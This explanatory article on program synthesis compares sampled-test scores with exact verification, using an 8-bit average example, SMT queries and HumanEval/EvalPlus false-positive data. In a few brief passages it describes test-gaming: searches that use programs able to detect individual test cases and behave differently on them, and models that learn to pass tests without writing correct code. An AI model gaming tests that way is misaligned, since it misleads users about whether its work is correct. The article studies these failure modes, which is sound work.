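# Proxy Scores on Sampled Test Cases versus Exact Verification in Program Synthesis

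## What is the difference between scoring a program on tests and verifying it?

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a given specification. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh write in *Program Synthesis* that computer scientists have regarded the problem as a holy grail since the 1950s, and that synthesis is now used in software engineering, data cleaning and computer-aided education.

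Early work treated synthesis as theorem proving, because a constructive proof that every input has a suitable output contains a program that computes that output. In *Search-based Program Synthesis*, Alur, Singh and colleagues (2018) report that automated tools of this kind proved difficult to build and scale. They describe an alternative in which the system searches a restricted set of programs for one that meets the specification. Such a search generates many programs, most of them wrong. The system can score each program by running it on a few inputs and counting the right answers, or it can try to verify that the program is right on every input the specification permits. A program with a perfect score can still be wrong on inputs that weren't tested.

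### Synthesis as a search

In *Dimensions in Program Synthesis*, Gulwani names three choices the designer of a synthesis system must make: how users express what they want, which space of programs to search, and how to search it. The space is often the set of expressions that a grammar can produce. A generator produces candidates, which are programs from this space that the search has not yet accepted. The simplest generator lists every expression in order of size. Others write programs at random and alter them.

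The search also uses a score to rank the candidates, a selection rule to determine which survive, and a stopping rule. For example, Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, searched for protocols that stop two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. Each run began with 150 random programs. In every round, the system picked 5 programs, made 150 new ones from them by small random changes, scored the new ones, and chose 5 survivors from the combined 155, with higher-scoring programs more likely to be chosen. The run ended when a program satisfied the whole specification or after 2,000 rounds.

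A specification here states what the program must do on every permitted input, but it need not describe how. For the maximum of two integers x and y, Alur and colleagues require that the result be at least x, be at least y, and equal one of the two. Sampled tests are weaker because they check only a finite set of inputs, against expected outputs or other checks, and leave out some permitted inputs. A number computed on sampled tests, such as the share that a candidate passes, is a proxy score when the search uses it to rank candidates in place of correctness on the full specification.

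### The average of two small integers

Computing the average of two unsigned integers, rounded down, is a small task that shows the difference between scoring a program on tests and verifying it. The task is a standard exercise in superoptimisation, the search for the fastest or shortest program equivalent to a given one. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) lists it among 25 benchmark tasks taken from the book *Hacker's Delight*, and Alur and colleagues use a 32-bit version to introduce synthesis for program optimisation. With 8-bit integers, which run from 0 to 255, there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 input pairs, few enough to check them all and get exact counts.

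The obvious program adds the two numbers and halves the sum, but it is wrong because machine words have a fixed width. As *Unrestricted Termination and Non-Termination Arguments for Bit-Vector Programs* (2014) explains, arithmetic on words of k bits works modulo 2^k, so an 8-bit sum of 256 or more overflows and loses 256. For 200 and 100, the machine computes 300 − 256 = 44, halves it, and returns 22 instead of 150. For each value of x, x values of y make the sum overflow, so the program gives an answer 128 too low for 0 + 1 + … + 255 = 32,640 pairs.

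A second attempt halves each number before adding, which prevents overflow. But halving an odd number drops the remaining half, so when both numbers are odd, the result is 1 too low. For 3 and 5, the program returns 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4. The same error occurs on all 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs of odd numbers.

Raymond Chen describes several correct versions in Microsoft's *On finding the average of two unsigned integers without overflow* (2022). The most compact is (x AND y) + (x XOR y)/2. AND keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, XOR keeps those that are 1 in exactly one of them, and the division rounds down. This program gives the correct average for all 65,536 pairs.

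Suppose a tester draws inputs only from 0 to 127, perhaps because small numbers seem typical. Two such numbers add up to at most 254, so the program that adds first passes every test.

| Candidate | Wrong pairs out of 65,536 | Share right on all pairs | Share right when both inputs are 0 to 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then halve | 32,640 | 50.2% | 100% |
| Halve, then add | 16,384 | 75% | 75% |
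| (x AND y) + (x XOR y)/2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

When the tests use only small inputs, "add, then halve" gets the same proxy score as the correct program, however many tests are run. It also scores higher than "halve, then add", even though "halve, then add" is right on more of the full domain. A program's error rate, written ε, is the probability that it is wrong on an input drawn from the test distribution, so it depends on both the program and the distribution. For "add, then halve", ε is about 0.498 when every pair of inputs is equally likely and 0 when the inputs stay below 128.

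The same mistake has survived in widely used code. Joshua Bloch's binary search in Java's standard library found the middle of an array by adding two positions and dividing by two. Bloch (2006) recounts in *Extra, Extra* that this line failed only for arrays of about a billion elements or more, and that about nine years passed before it broke someone's program and Sun, the company behind Java, received a report.

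### Two kinds of error

A test suite or a verifier can err in two directions. A false positive is a wrong program that it accepts, as the tests below 128 accept "add, then halve". A false negative is a correct program that it rejects or cannot decide. Tests produce false negatives when an expected output is wrong. For example, if a tester forgets about rounding down and writes 2 as the average of 1 and 2, the test will reject the correct program.

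An input on which a candidate violates the specification is a counterexample, and one counterexample proves the candidate wrong. The pair (200, 100), for example, is enough to rule out "add, then halve". Passing tests cannot prove a candidate correct while any permitted input remains untried. A quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM illustrated this difference. The reader needed only one failing case to reject each faulty version, but had to look for an argument that the correct version was right.

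Exact verification is a check whose acceptance guarantees that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. A verifier is a tool that carries out this check. Its most important property is soundness: it never accepts a program that violates the specification it received (a false positive). A sound verifier may well fail to accept a correct program (a false negative). Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, describe the strength of proof as "sound acceptance, not complete decision": a correct program can go unproved because the logic, the available libraries or the time budget is insufficient, and for some properties no algorithm decides every case.

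### Three ways to check every input

The most direct exact check is to run the candidate on every permitted input. For the 8-bit average, a loop over x and y compares the candidate's answer with a reference answer 65,536 times, which takes a fraction of a second. The reference can be slow or clumsy as long as it is correct. For example, it can copy both numbers into a wider type, add them without overflow, and halve the sum. If every answer matches, the candidate is correct, and nobody has to reason about its code. But two 32-bit integers have 2^64 input pairs, about 18 quintillion, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years. Bloch remarks that testing all possible inputs is "seldom feasible", and programs that read strings or lists of any length have infinitely many inputs.

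An SMT solver avoids the enumeration. It is a program that decides whether a logical formula over integers, bit vectors (machine words of fixed width) and similar data can be satisfied, that is, whether some choice of values makes the formula true. Verification turns the question round. Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020), in *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis*, write synthesis as the search for a program P such that, for all inputs x, the specification σ(P, x) holds. To check one candidate, they ask the solver for an input on which σ fails. If no such input exists, the specification holds everywhere. For the average the query is short enough to show whole, in SMT-LIB, the common input language of these solvers:

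```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 8))
(declare-const y (_ BitVec 8))

; specification: add in 9 bits, then drop the lowest bit
(define-fun spec () (_ BitVec 8)
  ((_ extract 8 1)
    (bvadd (concat #b0 x) (concat #b0 y))))

; candidate: (x AND y) + (x XOR y)/2
(define-fun cand () (_ BitVec 8)
  (bvadd (bvand x y) (bvlshr (bvxor x y) #x01)))

(assert (distinct spec cand))
(check-sat)
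```

The first line selects formulas over bit vectors, and the next two declare x and y as unknown 8-bit words. The specification puts a zero in front of each word so that the nine-bit sum cannot overflow. It then drops the lowest bit of the sum, which halves it, rounding down, and leaves eight bits. In the candidate, `bvlshr` shifts a word one place to the right, which also halves it. The `assert` line requires the two results to differ, and `check-sat` checks whether any x and y make them differ. The cvc5 solver's manual, *SMT Theories*, uses the same pattern to compare a branch-free version of the absolute-value function with the ordinary definition.

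For this candidate the solver returns `unsat`, which means no pair of inputs makes the results differ, so the program is correct on all 65,536 pairs. For "add, then halve", written `(bvlshr (bvadd x y) #x01)`, it returns `sat` and can also produce a counterexample, which is a pair of values for x and y that makes the formula true. This could be any of the 32,640 pairs the program gets wrong, such as x = 128 and y = 128, for which it returns 0. For "halve, then add", a possible counterexample is x = 1 and y = 1. *Basic Commands*, from the guide to the solver Z3, explains that the solver may also return `unknown` when it cannot determine whether the formula is satisfiable. A system that requires exact verification must then treat the candidate as unproved.

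The query needs bit vectors because mathematical integers never overflow, so a query that used integers would wrongly accept "add, then halve" as correct. In the standard, *FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) defines `bvadd` on m-bit words as addition modulo 2^m, which is exactly what the machine does. Course notes from Wellesley College demonstrate the difference by asking a solver for an x such that x + 1 is less than x. The solver finds none over the integers but finds x = 7 over signed 4-bit words.

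The third kind of exact check starts from a machine-readable proof, a file in which every step follows from earlier steps or from fixed axioms by a rule that a program can check. The proof for the average works digit by digit. Two binary digits a and b always satisfy a + b = 2(a AND b) + (a XOR b), as the cases 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2 show. Multiplying each position by its power of two and adding up gives x + y = 2(x AND y) + (x XOR y). Half of that is (x AND y) plus half of (x XOR y), and since the first term is a whole number, rounding affects only the second. The result is an average, so it cannot exceed the larger input, and the final addition cannot overflow. The same proof covers 8, 32 or 64 bits because it doesn't depend on the width of the words. Finding a proof may take ingenuity or a long search, but checking one does not. Amrollahi and colleagues describe proofs as certificates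 that a small trusted kernel checks, so there is no need to trust the person or program that wrote the proof. Solvers can also produce proofs. University of Freiburg's *RESOLUTE* is a format for proofs about SMT formulas, built up from the assertions in the query and a fixed stock of axioms, so that a separate program can check a solver's `unsat`.

### Why searches use tests anyway

A search may have to judge millions of candidate programs, and each test requires only one run of the program. A wrong candidate usually fails early, so the search can drop it without running the remaining tests. Exact verification of a single candidate generally takes far longer.

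Tests also work without a formal specification, which often doesn't exist. According to course notes from Carnegie Mellon University, a complete formal specification can be as complicated to write as the program itself. Examples are easier to provide. FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature described by Alur and colleagues, fills in a spreadsheet column after the user has typed a few entries. Given the input "Nancy FreeHafer" and the output "FreeHafer, N.", it produces a program that reformats names. Its users would not think of writing a logical formula about strings. But the examples leave much of the program's behavior unspecified. Polgreen and colleagues, whose own system uses a neural network to generate programs from examples, concede that it is hard to fully specify any non-trivial program with examples alone.

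The remaining reason for scoring on tests is partial credit. A search that improves programs by small changes has to choose which wrong program to start from, and a yes-or-no verdict can't rank them. For example, a verifier rejects both "halve, then add" and a program that always returns 0. On tests drawn evenly from all pairs, "halve, then add" scores about 75 per cent, while the constant 0 is right on only 3 of the 65,536 pairs. The higher score is a useful guide here because "halve, then add" is one term away from a correct program. Adding (x AND y AND 1), which is 1 exactly when both numbers are odd, repairs it, and Microsoft's post gives the repaired formula as one of its correct versions.

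Katz and Peled also needed graded scores, but they wanted to get them from a model checker, a verifier that explores all the states a system can reach. A plain model checker reports only whether a property is satisfied, so they extended theirs to distinguish, often in four levels, programs that satisfy a property in none of their executions, in some, in nearly all in a precise sense, or in all. The intermediate levels can guide the search, but the model checker has to run on every candidate. Most searches instead use graded scores from sampled tests, which take less computation.

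## Why does choosing the best-scoring program favour wrong ones?

A wrong program seldom passes a long series of random tests unless it fails only on rare inputs. But a search runs the same tests on thousands or millions of candidates and keeps those that pass, so it may well keep a wrong one. The probability of this depends on the number of tests, the number of candidates and the share of candidates that are correct.

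### The chance that one wrong program passes

Suppose a candidate has error rate ε and a tester draws m inputs independently from the test distribution. The candidate passes each test with probability 1 − ε, so it passes all m with probability (1 − ε)^m. This is at most e^(−εm), and the two are almost equal when ε is small.

An 8-bit average function might be right on every pair of inputs except (255, 255). If the tester draws pairs uniformly, ε is 1/65,536, and the function passes 1,000 tests with probability (1 − 1/65,536)^1,000, or about 98.5%. Amrollahi and colleagues similarly calculate that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes 1,000 tests about 90.5% of the time.

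| Error rate ε | Passes 32 tests | Passes 1,000 tests | Passes 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 ("halve, then add") | 0.01% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1/100 | 72.5% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1/1,000 | 96.8% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 1/65,536 (wrong only on (255, 255)) | 99.95% | 98.5% | 85.8% |

To catch the error at (255, 255) with 95% probability, the tester would need about 196,000 random tests, three times the number of pairs, because random draws repeat some pairs and miss others. Testing every pair once takes 65,536 tests and is certain to catch the error.

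### What changes with many candidates

Suppose a search has a list of N candidates, fixed before anyone draws the tests. Each candidate with an error rate of at least ε passes all m tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that at least one candidate this bad survives is at most N(1 − ε)^m.

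To keep that chance below a chosen limit δ, it is enough that N·e^(−εm) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is (13.8 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 1,680 tests. For a single candidate chosen in advance, ln N is 0 and about 300 tests are enough. Passing 300 tests is therefore good evidence for that one program. But if a million candidates each have an error rate of 0.01, about 49,000 of them will pass the same 300 tests.

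The bound comes from learning theory. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* proves it this way for any algorithm that returns a rule consistent with all its examples. The name refers to the principle of preferring simple explanations, or here, short programs. There are fewer short programs than long ones, so a search that returns only short programs has a smaller N and needs fewer tests.

### Searches that learn from their tests

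Most searches have no fixed list and use the scores to generate the next candidates, so the tests influence which programs are tried. Counting only the programs tried can then give a badly wrong answer. For example, a search could use the expected outputs of 1,000 tests of the average function to generate a single program that stores them in a table and returns 0 for every other pair. This program is wrong on more than 98% of all pairs. With N = 1, the bound would give it practically no chance of passing, but it always passes.

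The bound is valid again if N counts every program that the search could have returned under any draw of tests. *Occam's Razor* defines the set this way, as all the hypotheses that the algorithm might output. Unless more is known about the search, N must count the whole program space. If a program has ten instructions, each chosen from 1,024 options, there are 2^100 possible programs. The natural logarithm of 2^100 is 69.3, so with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the search needs (69.3 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 7,230 tests. This is only about 4.3 times as many tests as for a million candidates, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of N.

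Each extra bit of program length adds (ln 2)/ε tests to the number the bound requires, or about 69 when ε is 0.01. This is why the bound doesn't support the table. The table uses 24 bits for each test it stores, 8 for each of the two inputs and 8 for the output, so a table of 1,000 tests belongs to a space of at least 2^24,000 programs. The bound requires about 1.7 million tests for a space of that size. A richer program grammar also enlarges the space, and Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) prove in *Overfitting in Synthesis* that the number of wrong programs that fit a given set of examples never falls as the grammar grows.

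N can be smaller when each test run gives the search little information. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, analyses a loop that receives one bit per round, indicating whether the new candidate scored better than the old one. After k rounds there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers, so a search with no other source of information can end at no more than 2^k different programs. A hundred rounds therefore require as many tests as a hundred bits of program length, again about 7,230. For graded scores, Gallego proves that the amount by which a search can inflate its score grows with the square root of k divided by the number of test cases, and constructs a search that reaches this rate using programs that detect individual test cases and behave differently on them.

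Solved for the error rate, the bound gives ε < (ln N + ln(1/δ))/m. This limit is above zero for any finite number of tests, and halving it takes twice as many tests. An average function with an error rate just under 0.01 can still be wrong on 655 pairs. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, ruling out even a single wrong pair would take about 1.1 million random tests, nearly 17 times the number of pairs, and would still leave a 5% chance of missing the error.

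### What share of the survivors is correct

The probability that a surviving program is correct also depends on how many correct programs the search has generated. Suppose the search has produced 10 correct candidates and 1,000 wrong ones, where each wrong candidate has an error rate of 0.001, and it runs 1,000 tests. All 10 correct candidates pass. Each wrong one passes with probability 0.999^1,000, or 36.8%, so about 368 of them pass as well. Fewer than 3% of the roughly 378 survivors are correct.

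In general, if a share q of the candidates is correct and the rest have error rate ε, Bayes' theorem gives the share of correct programs among those that pass:

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − ε)^m).

*CVeDRL* (2026) also starts from this kind of prior share in its analysis of automatically generated tests. In the example, about 4,600 tests would make half the survivors correct, and about 7,550 would make 95% correct. Generating more candidates instead doesn't help, because ten times as many correct and wrong candidates would leave ten times as many survivors of each kind, and the share of correct survivors would stay below 3%.

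Real candidates have different error rates, and testing removes those with the highest rates first. With 1,000 wrong candidates at each of the error rates 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/65,536, a run of 1,000 tests would eliminate practically all of the first group and leave about 368 of the second and 985 of the third. The survivors are mostly the programs that further tests from the same distribution are least likely to catch.

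Testing works well when every wrong program has a fair chance of failing. *B4* (2024) proves that choosing the program that passes the most tests approaches 100% accuracy exponentially fast as the number of correct tests grows. The theorem requires wrong programs to have a pass probability below 1, so it does not cover "add, then halve" when all test inputs are below 128, because that program then passes every test.

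Many searches also choose among the surviving programs by length or speed, which often favours wrong programs because handling rare cases correctly takes extra instructions. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) describes an early superoptimiser by Massalin that tried instruction sequences from shortest to longest and took the first one that agreed with the original program on a set of tests. If the tests for the average used only inputs below 128, such a search would accept the two-operation program "add, then halve" before it reached the four-operation program (x AND y) + (x XOR y)/2.

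### Scores that give partial credit

Graded scores cause a different problem from all-or-nothing scores, because a program can get a high graded score without computing any part of the answer.

Schkufza and colleagues built STOKE, a superoptimiser that makes random changes to machine code. During the search, it runs each candidate on tests, 32 by default, and counts the wrong bits in its outputs. Candidates with fewer wrong bits score better, on the assumption that a candidate with most bits right has found part of the computation.

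One of their benchmark tasks is to round a number up to the next power of two, so that 5 becomes 8 and 100 becomes 128. A power of two has exactly one bit set to 1. A program that ignores its input and always returns zero therefore gets just one bit wrong per test. With 32 tests and 64-bit outputs there are 2,048 output bits, and this program matches 2,016 of them, or 98.4%, although it doesn't return a single correct answer. (The count assumes inputs from 1 to 2^63. For larger inputs the next power of two doesn't fit in 64 bits and overflows to zero, so the program is accidentally right.)

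A program that is one instruction short of correct can score far below one that computes nothing. A common method for this task subtracts 1 from the input, sets every bit below the highest 1 to 1, and adds 1. For an input of 5, the steps give 4, 7 and 8. Without the final addition, the program returns 7 (0111 in binary) instead of 8 (1000), so all four of these bits are wrong. For inputs drawn uniformly between 1 and 2^62, this program gets about 62 of the 64 bits wrong on average, a score of about 3%.

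STOKE failed to synthesise this function and two others from scratch. Schkufza and colleagues explain that in each case a simple, completely wrong program differs from the correct one in only a single bit. One of the other two tasks is to exchange two fields of bits within a word, and the wrong program there is close to one that returns its input unchanged. Schkufza and colleagues also expect trouble with any complex computation that ends in a single yes or no, since such an output cannot earn partial credit.

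The always-zero program never gets a perfect score, so it is not a false positive when the search requires one. But the search still gets stuck on it and finds no path of small improvements to a correct program. A search that returns its best candidate when time runs out could return the always-zero program.

### The optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law

Selection also makes the winning score misleading. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is expected to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because picking the highest estimate favours options whose estimates happen to be too high. In the paper's illustration, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate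 has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

Test scores behave the same way. Suppose 1,000 candidates are each right on 75% of inputs, make errors independently, and face the same 32 random tests. A typical candidate gets 24 right. The best gets about 31 right, a score of 96%, but its expected score on new tests is still 75%.

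In their correction to the original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the disappointment for options whose true values differ. It falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%. The curse is therefore strongest among candidates of nearly equal quality, such as those a search produces by making small changes to one good program.

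Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in a related kind of search. A language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, and the loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang then compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions the loop had never used. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the loop used 16 questions for selection, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256.

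They also prove that such a loop can make a program steadily worse while recording only gains. This can happen when every proposed change is slightly harmful but the differences are too small for the tests to detect reliably, because the loop still accepts changes that look better by chance. The loop is more likely to accept a harmful change if it tries more candidates per round, and less likely if it uses more test questions. The proof assumes new questions in every round. Most loops reuse their questions, which makes a current version with a lucky score hard to beat and may prevent some harmful changes. A decline that appeared in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs did not recur in their pre-registered ones, so the evidence for inflated scores is much stronger than the evidence for actual deterioration.

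Goodhart's law is the more general principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Amrollahi and colleagues apply it to language models trained to pass tests. Some wrong programs can pass the tests along with all the correct ones, so a model may learn to write programs that pass without learning to write correct ones.

Hu and Tang describe their drifting loop as a case of "regressional Goodhart", a term they take from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in which selecting for a high score also selects for random error in the measure. More tests reduce that problem, but they don't help with the always-zero program, because its score doesn't depend on a lucky sample. It would still match 98.4% of the bits on 32 million tests. To fix this, the designer has to change what the score counts.

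### When the tests are dependent, unrepresentative or wrong

The formula (1 − ε)^m holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose a tester draws one value of x at random and then runs 1,000 tests with that x and random values of y. Each test on its own is still a uniformly random pair, so "halve, then add" fails each one with probability 1/4. If the tests were independent, it would pass all of them with a probability of about 1 in 10^125. But it is wrong only when both numbers are odd, so it passes every test if x is even. Its real chance of passing all 1,000 is about one half, because the result depends almost entirely on the single draw of x.

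Choosing tests deliberately also breaks independence, but it can make a suite stronger. A tester who always includes the largest and smallest inputs will catch the error at (255, 255). Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not describe how people build benchmarks, and that curated tests can raise the effective error rate for known kinds of bug. Such tests don't help with kinds of bug that the tester hasn't thought of.

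The bound in *Occam's Razor* also limits a program's error only on the distribution that supplied the tests. Gallego describes a search for faster graphics-processor programs in which language models wrote the candidates. Two winning programs for a cryptographic task ran 8.36 and 6.87 times as fast as the starting program on uniformly distributed data. On data in which a few values were very common, they ran only 1.18 and 1.02 times as fast.

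Even a small share of broader tests can greatly improve the chance of catching a wrong program. If 5% of the tests for the average come from the full range and the rest stay below 128, "add, then halve" fails about 2.5% of the tests, so a sample of 100 catches it 92% of the time.

The derivations also assume that the expected outputs are right. A suite with even one wrong expected output accepts only wrong programs. If each test has a 1% chance of having a wrong expected output, 63% of suites with 100 tests contain at least one such test. *CVeDRL* derives that passing generated tests is evidence of correctness only if a test's expected output is right with a probability above 1/(1 + c), where c is the average share of a program's branches that the tests exercise. With c = 0.8, this threshold is about 56%.

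When the available tests cannot distinguish a wrong program from the correct one, there is a limit to how likely a passing program is to be correct. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) proves that this probability cannot exceed the prior probability of the correct programs divided by the prior probability of all programs that no available test distinguishes from the reference. For example, if a generator writes "add, then halve" nine times as often as a correct average, and all test inputs are below 128, a program that passes has at most a 10% chance of being correct, however many tests it passes.

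## How often does selection by tests return a wrong program?

GenProg repairs faulty programs by genetic programming, an evolutionary search over program code. It deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the same program, and it favours changes that pass more tests. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the 414 patches behind this claim in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). Only 110 patches gave the right outputs on the tests that GenProg had used, and only 5 of those were correct. These 5 patches repaired 2 of the 105 bugs. Each patch that Qi and colleagues judged wrong failed at least one test they had.

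Smith, Barr and colleagues tested GenProg and a similar random search on 998 buggy student programs in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They used one test suite to guide each repair and an independent, held-out suite to check it. The repairs often passed the first suite but broke behaviour it barely tested. On programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. The students' own fixes had the same weakness, and the tools did no worse. The instructor's solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the results may not apply to large software.

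### Adding tests to HumanEval and MBPP

More recent figures come from language models that write a whole function from a short description. HumanEval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2021, contains 164 such tasks in Python, with an average of 9.6 tests per task. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generates more tests. HumanEval+, the version of the benchmark enlarged with this tool, has an average of 764.1 tests per task.

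EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT a task's reference solution and some of its existing tests and asks for difficult inputs, which gives about 30 per task. A simpler program then alters these inputs according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. EvalPlus discards inputs that violate the task's input conditions, which Liu and colleagues wrote by hand for 83 of the tasks. It gets the expected outputs by running the reference solution.

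The method therefore depends on correct reference solutions, and 18 of the 164 in HumanEval were defective. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected the 31st of every month because a condition was missing brackets. None of the original tests exposed the error. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

They then tested 26 models on both versions. The table shows results for five of them, with one program per task and the published percentages converted to numbers of tasks.

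| Model | Passed the original tests | Passed the enlarged tests | Share of passing programs that then failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 13.8% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13.3% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 117 | 110 | 6.0% |
| Code Llama 34B | 85 | 70 | 17.6% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 26 | 20 | 23.1% |

About one in seven of GPT-4's passing programs failed the enlarged tests. The share differed enough between models to change their ranking. Phind-CodeLlama solved fewer tasks than ChatGPT on the original tests but more on the enlarged ones. These shares are estimates, since a program that passes 764 tests can still be wrong.

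The enlarged tests can also be wrong, as happened with MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems with three tests each. EvalPlus' *Benchmarks* page states that its enlarged version, MBPP+, has 35 times as many tests and uses 399 problems that people had checked by hand. In an early EvalPlus leaderboard file, the score of GPT-4-Turbo's November 2023 version fell from 83.5% to 70.7%, a loss of about 51 tasks, and Gemini Pro's fell from 72.9% to 57.9%. Taken at face value, 15% of GPT-4-Turbo's passing programs and 21% of Gemini Pro's were wrong.

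But EvalPlus later withdrew 21 of the 399 tasks because their checks were unreliable. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, then found 28 more tasks where every program that passed the original tests failed the enlarged ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a comparison function that raised errors on very large numbers. If these faults were already present when EvalPlus measured the early scores, they could explain much of the loss of 51 tasks. The figures for HumanEval+ are more reliable because Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested its reference solutions.

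These models all date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models pass the original HumanEval tests on nearly every task. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5 at 95.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 96.3% and o4-mini at 97.3%. These scores don't measure what share of the passing programs is wrong, and the shares found for the older models may not apply to current ones.

### Resampling until the tests pass

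HumanEval also scores models on many attempts per task. When ChatGPT wrote 100 programs for each task, at least one passed the original tests on 94.0% of tasks and the enlarged tests on 91.1%. So a correct program was usually among the hundred, but someone who has only the original tests can't tell it apart from the wrong programs that also pass them.

Stroebl and colleagues studied the simplest way to choose a program with tests, in which a model writes one program after another until one passes. This procedure returns a wrong program if one passes before the model writes a correct one. That risk matters because many researchers hoped the procedure would let a cheap, weak model match an expensive one, since even a model that is rarely right will eventually write a correct program.

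Suppose that on some task each new program is correct with probability p, and is wrong but passes the tests with probability f. If the tests never reject a correct program, each attempt ends the loop with probability p + f. However many attempts the system makes, the program it returns is correct with probability at most

p / (p + f).

As the limit on attempts rises, the chance of returning a correct program approaches P(correct | pass), the probability that a program is correct given that it has passed. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct (p = 0.3) and a 10% chance of being wrong but passing the tests (f = 0.1). One attempt returns a correct program 30% of the time, and a limit of five attempts raises this to 69%, but no number of attempts can raise it above 75%. The model therefore cannot match a stronger one that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt. With exact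 verification, f is 0, so the limit is 100% for any model that has some chance of writing a correct program. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct programs, the loop takes longer but the limit is still 100%, unless the verifier rejects all of them.

To measure this limit, Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP to decide which programs pass, and the enlarged tests to decide which of those are correct. They collected at least 50 programs for each model on each task, and 200 for most models on HumanEval. They dropped the 28 suspect tasks from MBPP+. They also dropped 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks on which some programs passed the enlarged tests but failed the original ones. This left 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

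P(correct | pass) rose almost linearly with a model's single-attempt accuracy, so it was lower for weaker models. This held across several model families, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command. For several of the weaker models, the limit on accuracy from repeated attempts was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so they couldn't match it with any number of attempts.

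Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write more fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well. Some of the effect would appear even if two models' wrong programs passed equally often. By the Bayes formula given earlier, the model that writes fewer correct programs would still have a lower share of correct ones among those that pass. The correlation alone doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

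The effect came mostly from tasks with poor tests. More than 10% of passing programs were wrong on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks. The relation between accuracy and false positives was even stronger there.

A wrong program that passes may also do more harm than no program, for example if it puts a security flaw into a product. In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for returning a correct program within K attempts, subtracted a fixed penalty for returning a wrong one, and gave 0 if nothing passed. They used 200 programs per HumanEval task and averaged over 1,000 random orderings. When the penalty was four times the reward, the best limit was at most five attempts for each of the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. These results ignore the cost of computing, so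 attempts beyond the best limit lowered the average score even when they were free.

A simple model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B explains why. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, and each attempt at them is correct with probability 0.87. The other 42% are hard, and each attempt is correct with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows the share of all tasks for which the loop ends at each attempt.

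| Attempt | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Fourth | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Total with no limit on attempts | 71.6% | 28.4% |

Each attempt is as good as the one before, but the remaining tasks are harder. The loop finishes about 90% of the easy tasks on the first attempt, and by the third attempt 97% of the unfinished tasks are hard. On those tasks, 63% of the programs that pass the tests are wrong.

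If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, it is best to stop after two attempts, which gives an average reward of 0.47 per task. Continuing without a limit lowers the average only slightly, to 0.43. If the penalty is four times the reward for a correct program, a single attempt averages 0.12, while continuing without a limit averages −0.42. Above about five times, even a single attempt has a negative average reward.

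Real models don't all follow this pattern. False positives became more common with more attempts for every model, but the increase was much slower for Code Llama and Command than for Llama 3.1 70B. The best number of attempts was therefore much higher for Code Llama and Command when the penalty for errors was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this difference between the models.

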